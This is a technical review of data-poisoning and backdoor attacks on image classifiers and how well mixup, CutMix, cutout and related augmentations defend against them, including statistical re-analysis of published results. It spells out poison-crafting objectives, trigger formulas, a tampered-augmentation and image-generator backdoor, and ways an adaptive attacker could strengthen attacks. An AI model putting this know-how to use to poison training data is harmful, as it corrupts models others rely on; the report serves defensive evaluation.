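A short calculation shows why alignment is enough. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the parameters by $-\alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}$, so for small $\alpha$ it changes the adversarial loss by approximately

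$$-\alpha\, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \cos\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients. As long as $\gamma$ is below 90 degrees, the victim lowers the attacker's loss by lowering its own. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the alignment stays clearly positive throughout, training approaches a point where the adversarial loss has zero gradient.

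That is a strong assumption for an attacker who aligns the gradients only on a surrogate, but the paper's measurements partly support it. In one comparison, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase of training on clean data. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With the Poison Frogs objective and the rest of the procedure unchanged, the success rate was 1.25%.

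### What mixing did to the three attacks

To test defenses against Witches' Brew, Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacker prepared for the usual flips and crops but not for the extra augmentation. In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues added tests of the two older attacks and of Witches' Brew on ImageNet. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report from the number of runs.

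| Attack | Victim's added augmentation | Runs | Success rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | none | 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| | CutMix | 20 | 75% | 51–91% |
| | cutout | 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| | mixup | 20 | 45% | 23–68% |
| | four-way mixup | 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
| | MaxUp with cutout | 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
| Poison Frogs | none | 20 | 80% | 56–94% |
| | mixup | 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
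| | CutMix | 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |
| Convex Polytope | none | 20 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| | mixup | 20 | 70% | 46–88% |
| | CutMix | 20 | 50% | 27–73% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | none | 10 | 90% | 56–99.7% |
| | mixup | 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
| | four-way mixup | 10 | 30% | 7–65% |

CutMix did little against Witches' Brew, which has no small triggers, as expected if CutMix works mainly by cutting up such triggers. Four-way mixup did far better than two-way mixup. This is consistent with the idea that mixing more images dilutes the poisons further, and also with the idea that it makes the victim's training differ more from the training the attacker simulated.

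The attack succeeded 60% of the time against cutout alone and 5% of the time against MaxUp with four cutouts, so most of the protection came from choosing the version of each image with the highest loss. Borgnia and colleagues take this as evidence that MaxUp smooths the decision boundary.

They attribute the gap between the two older attacks to how the attacker makes the poisons. Poison Frogs crafts each poison independently, and each poison's features have to match the target's almost exactly, so a small disturbance ruins it. Convex Polytope tolerates more error because the target's features only have to be in or near the region between the poisons' features. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure where the features ended up after mixing.

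The 2021 paper gives the same CIFAR-10 success rates as the 2020 paper for mixup, four-way mixup, CutMix and cutout, presumably from the same runs, so it isn't a replication. The two papers give different image weights for four-way mixup, and it is unclear which version produced the 5%.

### How much can 20 runs show?

A success rate of 5% in 20 runs means that the attack worked once. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of seeing at most one success is

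$$(1-p)^{20} + 20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}.$$

If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of at most one success in 20 runs falls to 2.5% at $p \approx 0.25$. The probability of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^{20}$, falls to 2.5% at $p \approx 0.001$. One success in 20 is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. An attacker might well accept a one-in-four chance, so a measured 5% doesn't show that the defense stops the attack. The 2021 paper gives 5.26% for MaxUp, which is one success in 19, so apparently not every figure comes from 20 runs.

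Fisher's exact test gives stronger evidence for some of these differences than for others. If mixup had no effect on Witches' Brew, a gap as large as 18 versus 9 successes would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The advantage of four-way over two-way mixup is similarly well supported, at 0.8%. For CutMix, with 15 successes against 18, the figure is 41%, so the experiment doesn't show that CutMix helped. Cutout is borderline at 6%.

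If CutMix had no effect against Convex Polytope, a reduction this large would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. For mixup's reduction, the probability is 9%, so its effect is less certain. All these figures assume that the runs are independent. If every defense was tested on the same 20 targets, comparing results target by target could be more precise, but the papers report only averages.

On ImageNet, four-way mixup probably reduced the attack's success rate (p = 0.02). The rate fell from 90% to 50% with ordinary mixup, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The attack succeeded five times against ordinary mixup and three times against four-way mixup, which is no evidence that four-way mixup was the better defense there.

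The size of the ImageNet attack is also unclear. Borgnia and colleagues give the poisoning budget as 0.01% of the training set "as in the original work", but Geiping and colleagues used 0.05% and 0.1%. The difference matters because all the poisons come from one class. On ImageNet, 0.01% is about 130 images, a tenth of an average class, and 0.1% is practically the whole class. The 90% success rate without a defense looks more like the result of a 0.1% budget, since Geiping and colleagues reached 80% with 0.05% and perturbations of 8/255. If so, the attacker controlled nearly every image in a class such as Labrador retrievers, which would be an unusually severe test of the defense.

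### Ordinary training already weakens the older attacks

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much the success of published attacks depends on convenient test conditions. They recreated the original experiments with random targets and 100 trials each, which limits the standard error to five percentage points, and then changed one condition at a time.

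| Condition | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated original setup | 92% | 88% |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (unchanged setup) |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Network type unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Normalization, flips, crops and standard optimizer | 51% | 12% |
| Target image mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% |

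The "standard optimizer" is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which replaced the Adam optimizer used in the original experiments. With Adam and the same augmentation, the rates were 42% and 37%, so the switch weakened Convex Polytope but not Poison Frogs. For Convex Polytope in the standard setting, the main text gives 19.09% and the appendix 12%, but by either figure the attack lost most of its effectiveness.

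Mirroring the target is a particularly mild change. The smuggler from the luggage example would need the airport's camera to take almost exactly the picture used to craft the poisons.

These results change how mixing's success against Poison Frogs should be interpreted. Borgnia and colleagues ran both older attacks using Schwarzschild and colleagues' code. Against undefended networks, the attacks succeeded 80% and 95% of the time, close to the rates for the recreated originals and far above the 22% and 33% in the benchmark's stricter test, which allows perturbations of only 8/255 and pretrains the network on separate data. The undefended networks were therefore probably trained without even flips and crops.

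If that is right, mixup cut Poison Frogs' success rate to 5%, but so did several changes that weren't meant as defenses. Ordinary good practice cut Convex Polytope's success rate to between 12% and 19%, well below the 70% with mixup and the 50% with CutMix. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Schwarzschild and colleagues changed how the victim pretrained its network and Borgnia and colleagues don't say at which stage they mixed images. Still, a developer who trains in the usual way may already have more protection against Convex Polytope than these mixup and CutMix results suggest.

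The older attacks rarely succeed against networks trained from scratch. With 500 poisons and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Poison Frogs succeeded in 1.3% of trials, Convex Polytope in 0.7% and Bullseye Polytope in 2.3%. Witches' Brew averaged 26%, with 45% on the network type that the attacker used as a surrogate, 25% on a similar one and 8% on a quite different one. The Witches' Brew results are therefore the most informative about mixing as a defense for such networks.

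Flips and crops can also weaken Witches' Brew if the attacker does not account for them. Geiping and colleagues succeeded every time when neither side used augmentation. Their success rate fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it and recovered to 91.25% when the attacker simulated it while crafting the poisons. The drop to 32.5% is larger than mixup's later reduction from 90% to 45%, even though flips and crops are not usually considered a security measure. Some of mixup's effect surely also comes from the attacker not anticipating it, since the success rate against four-way mixup rose sharply once the attacker trained the surrogate with it.

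All of this evidence is several years old and comes from closely connected researchers. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-authored the papers that introduced the three attacks, the benchmark and both papers by Borgnia and colleagues. This probably helped them run the attacks correctly, but it also means that the experiments aren't independent confirmation. Every victim in the Witches' Brew tests of mixing was a ResNet-18, so the results don't show how larger networks would behave. Borgnia and colleagues also didn't test mixing against Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded 85% of the time in the benchmark when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network known to the attacker. Convex Polytope succeeded 33% of the time in the same setting.

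## Which backdoor triggers does augmentation stop?

CutMix stops most backdoors that use a small patch. Results are mixed for triggers that cover or warp the whole image, and researchers have seldom tested augmentation on its own against them.

A trigger is a rule for changing an image. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, sort triggers into local patterns, global patterns, invisible perturbations and semantic triggers, which are real features such as a special pair of glasses or racing stripes on a car. Most of the experiments use one of these:

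| Trigger | What the attacker does to image $x$ |
|---|---|
| Patch | $x' = M \odot x + (\mathbf{1}-M) \odot p$, where $M$ is 0 inside a small square and $p$ is the patch |
| Blend | $x' = (1-\rho)\,x + \rho\, t$, where $t$ is a fixed full-size picture and $\rho$ is often 0.1 |
| Sinusoid | adds $\Delta \sin(2\pi f c / W)$ to column $c$, which makes faint vertical stripes |
| Warp | $x'(u) = x(u + w(u))$, where $w$ shifts each position $u$ slightly |
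| Hidden trigger | adds a small optimized perturbation in training and a visible patch only at test time |

The labels on the poisoned images matter as much as the trigger's shape. In BadNets, the usual patch attack, the attacker stamps the patch on deer, frogs and ships and relabels them "truck". Nothing else in those pictures suggests a truck, so the network has to learn the patch. A clean-label attacker stamps only real trucks, which the network can recognize without the patch, so the backdoor is weaker.

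### Small patches

Borgnia and colleagues tested the weaker, clean-label version in both of their papers, with a 4 × 4 patch and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Added augmentation | All of the class patched: 2020 | 2021 | 10% of the class patched: 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

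When every truck image has the patch, CutMix removes most of the backdoor but mixup has no effect. When only 500 of the 5,000 truck images have it, mixup also helps, as the broken-shortcut explanation predicts.

The two papers report different results for CutMix, 36% and 14.1%, but chance could account for much of the gap. The 2020 figures average four runs and the 2021 figures average 20, with a different pair of classes in each run. Neither paper reports the spread across runs. In an average of four, one run in which the backdoor worked perfectly would add 25 percentage points.

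The set-ups may also have differed. In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues put the patch in a random place on each image, while the 2020 paper doesn't specify its position. A moving patch is probably harder to learn, which would fit the attack's lower success rate without any defense (45.6% in 2021, against 57% in 2020). The equal mixup weights described in the 2021 paper, which cut a patch's contrast by at least half, could explain why mixup did better that year, but not why CutMix did.

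The 2021 numbers are more reliable because they come from more runs. At 14.1%, about one patched image in seven still triggers the backdoor, and an attacker with a working trigger can try again with another image.

### Clean-label attacks that do more than stamp a patch

Borgnia and colleagues also tried two more elaborate attacks in 2021. In the first, which they call the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts images of trucks to make them hard for a network to recognize, then adds the patch. The network then learns to rely on the patch instead of the truck's own features. In the second, the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker keeps the patch out of the training data. The attacker instead perturbs truck images until their features inside the network match those of patched deer, much as Poison Frogs matches the features of a single target.

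| Attack | No defense | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |

These rates are averages of 20 trials and are all multiples of five percentage points, which suggests that each trial checked a single patched image. If so, all four reductions are statistically significant by Fisher's exact test (p is about 0.02 for mixup and 0.003 or less for CutMix). The difference between mixup and CutMix is not significant, since it is only two successes in each row.

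The hidden-trigger result does not fit well with the idea that CutMix works by cutting triggers apart. The training images contain only a faint perturbation over the whole picture, with no patch to cut, yet CutMix still reduced the attack's success rate to 10%. The attack may be fragile. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Sleeper Agent* as effective only for hand-picked pairs of classes and only when the victim builds on a fixed pretrained network that the attacker knows. Feature matching of this kind also became far less effective under mixing in the Poison Frogs tests.

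### Patterns over the whole picture

CutMix should have more trouble with a trigger that covers the whole image. Suppose every truck image has faint stripes from edge to edge. If CutMix replaces a quarter of a truck image with a piece of a deer image, the stripes cover three quarters of the result and the label is 0.75 truck. The network could predict that label from the stripes alone, just as it can from a faded patch under mixup.

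The direct tests are less clear-cut than this argument. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tried to erase existing backdoors from networks by training them further, apparently on a small set of clean images. Its cutout covered only one 3 × 3 square per image.

| Trigger | Before | After mixup | After cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.97% | 99.11% | 15.30% |
| Sinusoid | 99.91% | 52.11% | 99.95% |

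The paper's results don't fit well with its conclusion that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger. Mixup barely weakened the blended trigger, even though that trigger is one fixed picture mixed faintly into many others, which is about as close to mixup as a trigger can get. Cutout nearly removed the same backdoor by blanking 9 of 1,024 pixels. That leaves more than 99% of the pattern in place, so cutout can't have worked by cutting the trigger apart. The same cutout had no effect on the sinusoidal trigger, so success against one whole-image pattern is probably weak evidence that an augmentation will work against another.

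Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide more evidence in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, but they combine augmentation with a filter. They first train a network that is meant to learn the backdoor. Within a few epochs it becomes confident about poisoned images, and the filter sets aside the images it is most confident about. They then train a second network on the rest, using a new augmentation called AttentionMix. Finally, they relabel the suspicious images and also train the second network on those.

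The attacker here is stronger than the one in the experiments by Borgnia and colleagues. In every row below except the clean-label one, the attacker poisons 10% of the images and relabels them.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | No defense | Filter only | Filter and AttentionMix | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 patch | 100% | 10.01% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| Blend | 99.76% | 76.70% | 1.42% | 0.63% |
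| Warp (WaNet) | 95.84% | 90.97% | 25.16% | 0.54% |
| Different trigger for each image | 95.18% | 93.04% | 50.01% | 1.13% |
| Clean-label patch | 96.93% | 2.70% | 2.09% | 1.01% |

The blended trigger still works after filtering but rarely works once AttentionMix is added. Mixing can therefore defeat a pattern that covers the whole image, at least after a filter has removed some of the poisoned images. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues replaced AttentionMix in the complete method, the blended trigger succeeded 1.07% of the time with ordinary CutMix and 3.49% with mixup. The filter and AttentionMix together reduced the sinusoidal trigger's success rate from 64.79% to 3.40%, although the paper doesn't show how much of that drop came from the filter.

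So cutting doesn't always fail when the trigger covers the whole image. However, none of these experiments tests plain CutMix without a filter against a blended or sinusoidal trigger, which is the case a developer who only switches on CutMix would face.

### Warps, and blending the part that matters

A warping trigger bends the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. The bend is always the same, so the network learns to recognize it. Any large piece of a warped image is still warped, so CutMix will usually carry some of the trigger into the mixed image.

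*WaNet* (2021), which introduced the attack, reports success rates near 100% on four datasets. In a crude physical test, the researchers used a phone to photograph 50 warped images on a screen, and 96% of them still triggered the backdoor. But the original attack assumes an unusually powerful attacker. As *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) points out, the attacker has full control of training, which is much more than the ability to add images to a dataset.

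That control lets the attacker use a "noise mode", which adds randomly warped images with correct labels to the training data so that only one particular warp sets off the backdoor. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* found that this mode significantly reduces the attack's effectiveness. Random warping might therefore be a useful augmentation against warp triggers, though the noise mode wasn't designed to test that.

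AttentionMix was the one augmentation in these tests that its designers built with such stealthy triggers in mind. It responds to a flaw in an earlier method, Attentive CutMix, which finds the region of an image that most influences the network and pastes it onto another image. In a poisoned image, that region is often the trigger, so the method can copy a complete trigger into a clean picture. AttentionMix blends the region instead:

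1. Add up the squared activations of the network's last feature maps to get an attention map $A_1$ for the first image, and do the same for the second image to get $A_2$. Scale both maps to the size of the image and to values from 0 to 1.
2. Mark every pixel where $A_1$ is at least 0.1. In this method, the mask $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere.
3. Compute how much of each image's total attention falls inside the region:

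$$w_1 = \frac{\sum M \odot A_1}{\sum A_1}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\sum M \odot A_2}{\sum A_2}.$$

4. Keep the first image outside the region, and inside it blend the two images in proportion to $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\tilde{x} = (\mathbf{1}-M) \odot x_1 + M \odot \frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2}{w_1 + w_2}.$$

5. Mix the labels to match:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-w_1)\,y_1 + w_1\,\frac{w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2}{w_1+w_2}.$$

Suppose the region holds 80% of the attention in a picture of a patched truck, and the same area holds 20% of the attention in a picture of a deer. The blend is then 80% truck and 20% deer, the label is 0.84 truck, and the patch keeps 80% of its contrast. If the region also held 80% of the deer picture's attention, the patch would keep only half its contrast. AttentionMix therefore fades a trigger least when it lands on the other picture's background, where a corner trigger would usually land. The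 low threshold of 0.1 probably helps fade the trigger, since it makes the region larger and more likely to overlap with the deer.

The filter and AttentionMix together left an attack success rate of 25.16% against warps and 50.01% against triggers that differ from image to image. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also report much higher rates, 75.33% and 76.34% respectively, measured just before the final stage of the complete method. Clean accuracy was also slightly lower at that point, so the network may have had less training. By either measure, much of the protection against these two triggers comes from the final stage, and AttentionMix alone would be a poor defense.

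Their comparison with other augmentations is hard to use here because it reports identical results for warps and image-specific triggers. For both, the complete method has an attack success rate of 42.10% with mixup and 53.23% with CutMix, and the clean accuracies also match to the last digit. This is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which attack the numbers belong to. On the clean-label attack, the complete method with mixup left a success rate of 20.03%, whereas the filter without mixing left 2.70%. Mixup, or its interaction with the relabelling, seems to have restored the backdoor.

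### Triggers found by optimization

Sleeper Agent brings the hidden trigger to networks trained from scratch. It uses the same gradient matching as Witches' Brew, but the attacker wants a whole class of patched images misclassified, so the adversarial loss is an average over that class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+p,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}})\big],$$

where $x$ is drawn from the class under attack (say, deer), $p$ is the patch and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's label. Souri and colleagues perturb the trucks on which a clean surrogate has the largest training gradients, because those images influence training most. They also pause the crafting several times to retrain the surrogate on the poisons made so far, which brings it closer to the network the victim will end up with. Together, the two additions raise the success rate by more than 250%.

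On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, patched images fooled a ResNet-18 85.27% of the time with 500 poisoned images and 24.71% with 50. The attacker already simulates ordinary augmentation when crafting the poisoned images, so flips and crops offer little protection. Results against Witches' Brew are probably the best guide to how well stronger mixing would work against this attack, because the two attacks share a method. CutMix made little difference against Witches' Brew, while four-way mixup worked well until the attacker prepared for it.

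Two later clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, both use a surrogate network. Narcissus uses it to optimize the trigger itself, and COMBAT uses it to optimize a second network that produces triggers. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks, along with Sleeper Agent, on small datasets that they enlarged by using an image generator to make four variations of each original image. They compared each attack on natural images with the same attack on the generated ones.

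| Attack | Natural images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |

In these averages over six datasets, the attacks look weaker on generated images, but they were already weak. Sleeper Agent reached only 10.41% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, about the same as random guessing, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about defending against it on a full dataset. Narcissus was slightly more successful on generated faces than on natural ones (75.20% against 73.20%).

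### Searching for a transformation that works

If the best augmentation depends on the trigger, a defender could search for a combination that covers many triggers. Qiu and colleagues did so by testing 71 image transformations against a library of known backdoors. They kept six and divided them between two stages. First, the trainer fine-tunes the suspect network for a few epochs on clean images altered by one set of transformations, which weakens the backdoor. Then a second set alters each incoming image before the fine-tuned network classifies it, which damages the trigger.

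Qiu and colleagues report that their defense significantly reduced the success rates of eight attacks, whose triggers included square patches, watermarks and invisible perturbations, and that it did better than five earlier defenses. Unlike mixup and CutMix, it needs clean images and an extra step for every prediction. They make no claim about unknown attacks, arguing that a universal defense is extremely difficult because a trigger can have any size, position and content. They also exclude semantic triggers. Converting images to greyscale, for example, would hide a car's green color but usually not its racing stripes.

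In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from a smaller search. They applied crops, flips, rotations, blurs, noise, colour changes and cutout to triggered test images and found no single transformation that stopped all three of their attacks. Cropping to half of the picture and flipping it upside down worked best, but this also cut accuracy on clean images to about 20%.

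Augmentation can instead be used in training. A network with a backdoor labels cropped and flipped versions of its own training images, and a new network learns from those labels rather than the attacker's. The backdoored network also labels a larger set of unlabeled images, some of which the attacker has poisoned as well. When 1% of that larger set carried a grey 5 × 5 patch, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 2.40%, but when 10% did, it fell only to 75.02%. The success rate of the clean-label version fell from 99.63% to 44.90%. Accuracy dropped by roughly ten percentage points in each case, which is a large loss for such uneven protection.

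### Augmentation that plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the augmentation code itself. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) demonstrated this with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of the same picture. The tampered function produced only correctly labeled images that the genuine AugMix could also have produced, but the researchers controlled which ones it produced so that the network would learn a trigger. After ten clean epochs, ten tampered batches were enough for the trigger to work 95.77% of the time. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, though a careful reading of the source code could.

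An image generator is harder to inspect. Xiang and colleagues hide their trigger inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that turns a picture into a compressed code $z$, adds noise to it and gradually removes the noise again. Partway through, their attack changes the code to

$$z' = (1+w)\,z + b,$$

with the same $w$ and $b$ for every poisoned image. The attacker chooses them beforehand so that a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the attacker's class. The remaining steps of the generator smooth over the visible traces. With 20% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average over the six datasets, from 39.91% on a set with 196 types of car to 98.27% on the reduced CIFAR-10. Twenty people who knew what to look for tried to pick the poisoned picture out of five and did no better than chance.

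Xiang and colleagues explain why older triggers do worse on generated images by measuring how confident a clean network remains in the correct class after the trigger is added. When confidence is high, the picture is still easy to classify by its content, so a network gains little in training from learning the trigger. The measure rose from 0.33 to 0.45 on their ImageNet subset, as their explanation predicts. On a dataset of pets it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, yet Narcissus still fell from 32.44% to 11.15%, so something else must be contributing.

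Both attacks require control over the augmentation software or the generated images, which an ordinary poisoner lacks. A trainer can largely avoid these attacks by using mixup or CutMix, which take only a few lines of code each and don't need someone else's generator.

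## What happens when the attacker plans for augmentation?

An attacker who knows which augmentation the victim uses can recover much of the success rate that the augmentation took away, but how much depends on the method. Planning for the augmentation helped the Witches' Brew attack far more against four-way mixup than against MaxUp with cutout.

### Two ways to prepare

A poisoned image's effect on training depends on the state of the victim's network and on the augmented version of the image that the network receives, and the attacker has to guess both.

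The attacker can improve the first guess by training the surrogate with the victim's augmentation. A network trained with mixup has different parameters from one trained on plain images, so a perturbation that produces the right gradient on a plain-image surrogate may produce the wrong one on a victim trained with mixup.

To improve the second guess, the attacker can alter the poisons during crafting in the way the victim will alter them later, and optimize the average result. The technique is called *expectation over transformation*. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for attacks on finished networks. They wanted an altered image $x'$ that a classifier assigns to a wrong class $y_t$ from any angle and in any light, so they solved

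$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is a distribution of random transformations, $x$ is the original image and $d$ measures the visible difference between two images. Nobody can compute the average exactly, but a few random draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$ give a usable estimate of its gradient:

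$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log P(y_t \mid t_i(x')).$$

Athalye and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each one under 1,000 random rotations, shifts, rescalings and changes in brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a toy turtle with an optimized surface pattern, and the classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

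A poisoner can use the same idea with the alignment measure from Witches' Brew:

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{B}_A(\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_A$ is the alignment loss $\mathcal{B}$, computed on the altered poisons $A(x_i + \Delta_i)$ and their altered labels. Witches' Brew already computes the loss this way for shifts, crops and flips, with one new random draw at every step. Extending this to mixing is mathematically simple, because raising a poisoned pixel by one unit raises the mixed pixel by $\lambda$ under mixup, and by one or zero under CutMix.

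### Why cutting should be harder to plan for

Two-way mixup and CutMix remove the same fraction of a perturbation on average. In mixup with $\alpha = 1$, a poisoned image has an average weight of one half. In CutMix, each pixel of a mixture comes from one of two images. Either image is equally likely to supply the background or the rectangle, so a given poisoned pixel survives half the time.

Mixup lowers the contrast of the whole pattern but keeps the pixels in proportion to one another. If a pattern works at half strength, the attacker has solved most of the problem, especially since $\mathcal{B}$ measures only the gradient's direction, not its length. CutMix includes a different fragment of the pattern each time and often separates pixels that work only in combination, so the attacker would have to make every region of the image useful by itself. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider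 range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, but a poisoner's perturbation budget is fixed.

### The adaptive results

Borgnia and colleagues tested only the first kind of preparation and otherwise left their CIFAR-10 experiment unchanged. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals. For cutout and mixup, the intervals are based on an assumed number of runs, the smallest that could produce the reported percentage.

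| Victim's added augmentation | Unaware attacker | Prepared attacker | True rates compatible with the prepared result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% | 68–99% |
| cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 54–96% |
| mixup | 45% | 72.73% | 39–94% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 36–81% |
| four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 32–77% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 6–44% |

The attack success rates for cutout and mixup don't fit the reported number of runs. Both papers say the figures are averages over 20 runs, and each run either succeeds or fails, so every rate should be a multiple of 5%. But the rate for cutout is 81.25%, and the rate for mixup is 72.73% (72% in the 2020 paper). The smallest experiments that fit are 13 successes in 16 runs for cutout and 8 in 11 for mixup. Perhaps some runs crashed or never finished. The cutout rate would also fit 65 successes in 80 runs, the number used in the original Witches'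 Brew paper (ten targets with eight victim networks each). In that case the runs would not be independent, because eight networks would share each set of poisons.

With so few runs, only the change for four-way mixup between the two columns is well established. If preparation made no difference, a jump from 1 success to 11 would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. For the others, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.26 for mixup (taking 8 in 11), 0.28 for cutout (taking 13 in 16), 0.34 for MaxUp and 0.50 for CutMix. Preparation very likely helps the attacker against mixup and cutout too, given its effect on four-way mixup, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

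CutMix's measured worst case is 75%, from the unprepared attacker, even though the prepared attacker reaches only 60%. The lower figure can't count in CutMix's favour, because an attacker who knows that the victim uses it can still craft the poisons on an ordinary surrogate, and can train a few test networks to find out which version works best.

The results don't support Borgnia and colleagues' conclusion that CutMix improves on mixup in the adaptive setting. The worst cases are practically equal, at 75% and about 73%. Even the difference they had in mind, 60% against 73%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). MaxUp with cutout is the only method in the table that still stops most prepared attacks, and its advantage over no added augmentation is far too large to be due to chance.

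The cutout result casts further doubt on the idea that CutMix resists preparation because the attacker can't know where the cut will fall. Cutout's square is just as unpredictable, yet the prepared attack succeeded against it 81% of the time. If CutMix really is harder to plan for, the reason probably includes something else that sets it apart from cutout, which removes less of the image (at most a quarter with the usual settings) and never mixes in content or labels from other images.

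### Was this the strongest possible attack?

The attacker probably did not prepare fully for input mixing. The attacker computed gradients on a network trained on mixed images, but apparently crafted the poisons using only shifts, crops and flips, without mixing them.

Research on test-time attacks gives good reason to worry about a gap like this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a finished network. Nearly all of the defenses had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, and most did not give even partial protection. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. One common mistake in the original tests was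 to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

Several of their lessons carry over to poisoning:

- The attack should include the full defense, above all any step that changes the input. One of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, uses mixup on test images, and they list it as an example of this lesson. The adaptive version of Witches' Brew falls short here because it leaves the mixing out of the crafting.
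- The attacker's loss should be a good stand-in for success, so that a better value really means a stronger attack. Alignment on a single surrogate is a doubtful stand-in when the victim's network will go through many different states.
- The evaluator should try several ways of optimizing the loss. Borgnia and colleagues report one adaptive attack per augmentation. For their later experiments with mixup and added noise, *DP-InstaHide* mentions an "improved adaptive attack" but does not explain the improvement.

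Tramèr and colleagues also argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis. They say a defense needs a strong adaptive test before anyone can claim that it works, but they don't claim that the ideas behind the broken defenses are worthless.

A test-time attacker with full access can keep improving an altered image by checking it against the network under attack, but a poisoner can't, because the victim's network doesn't exist yet. Adaptive attacks may therefore weaken poisoning defenses less than they weakened the thirteen test-time defenses.

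In a fuller test of mixing, the attacker would blend the poisons with random partner images at every crafting step, using the victim's mixture width and labels, and average over several draws. For MaxUp, the attacker would generate four cutouts and keep the one with the highest loss on the surrogate, although the victim's network might pick a different one. The attacker could also periodically retrain the surrogate on the unfinished poisons, as in Sleeper Agent, or put the mixing inside MetaPoison's simulated training steps. Witches' Brew takes little enough compute that even ten or twenty draws per step would be feasible.

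Simulating flips and crops restored nearly all of the success that Witches' Brew had lost to them. If simulating mixing worked half as well, the attack's success rate against four-way mixup would rise considerably above 55%. Apart from sampling error, the figures for prepared attackers are best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Backdoors that expect to move

Borgnia and colleagues ran no adaptive tests for backdoors, though a patch attacker has easy options, such as stamping the same patch in all four corners. CutMix seems to work against patches mainly by producing mixtures that have a partial "truck" label but no patch. With CutMix's usual random rectangles, a single 4 × 4 patch in one corner is entirely absent from about 45% of the mixtures that contain a patched truck. With a patch in each corner, only about 11% of the mixtures would contain no part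 of a patch. Training would then do much less to teach the network what a truck looks like. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and four patches are also easier for a person to spot.

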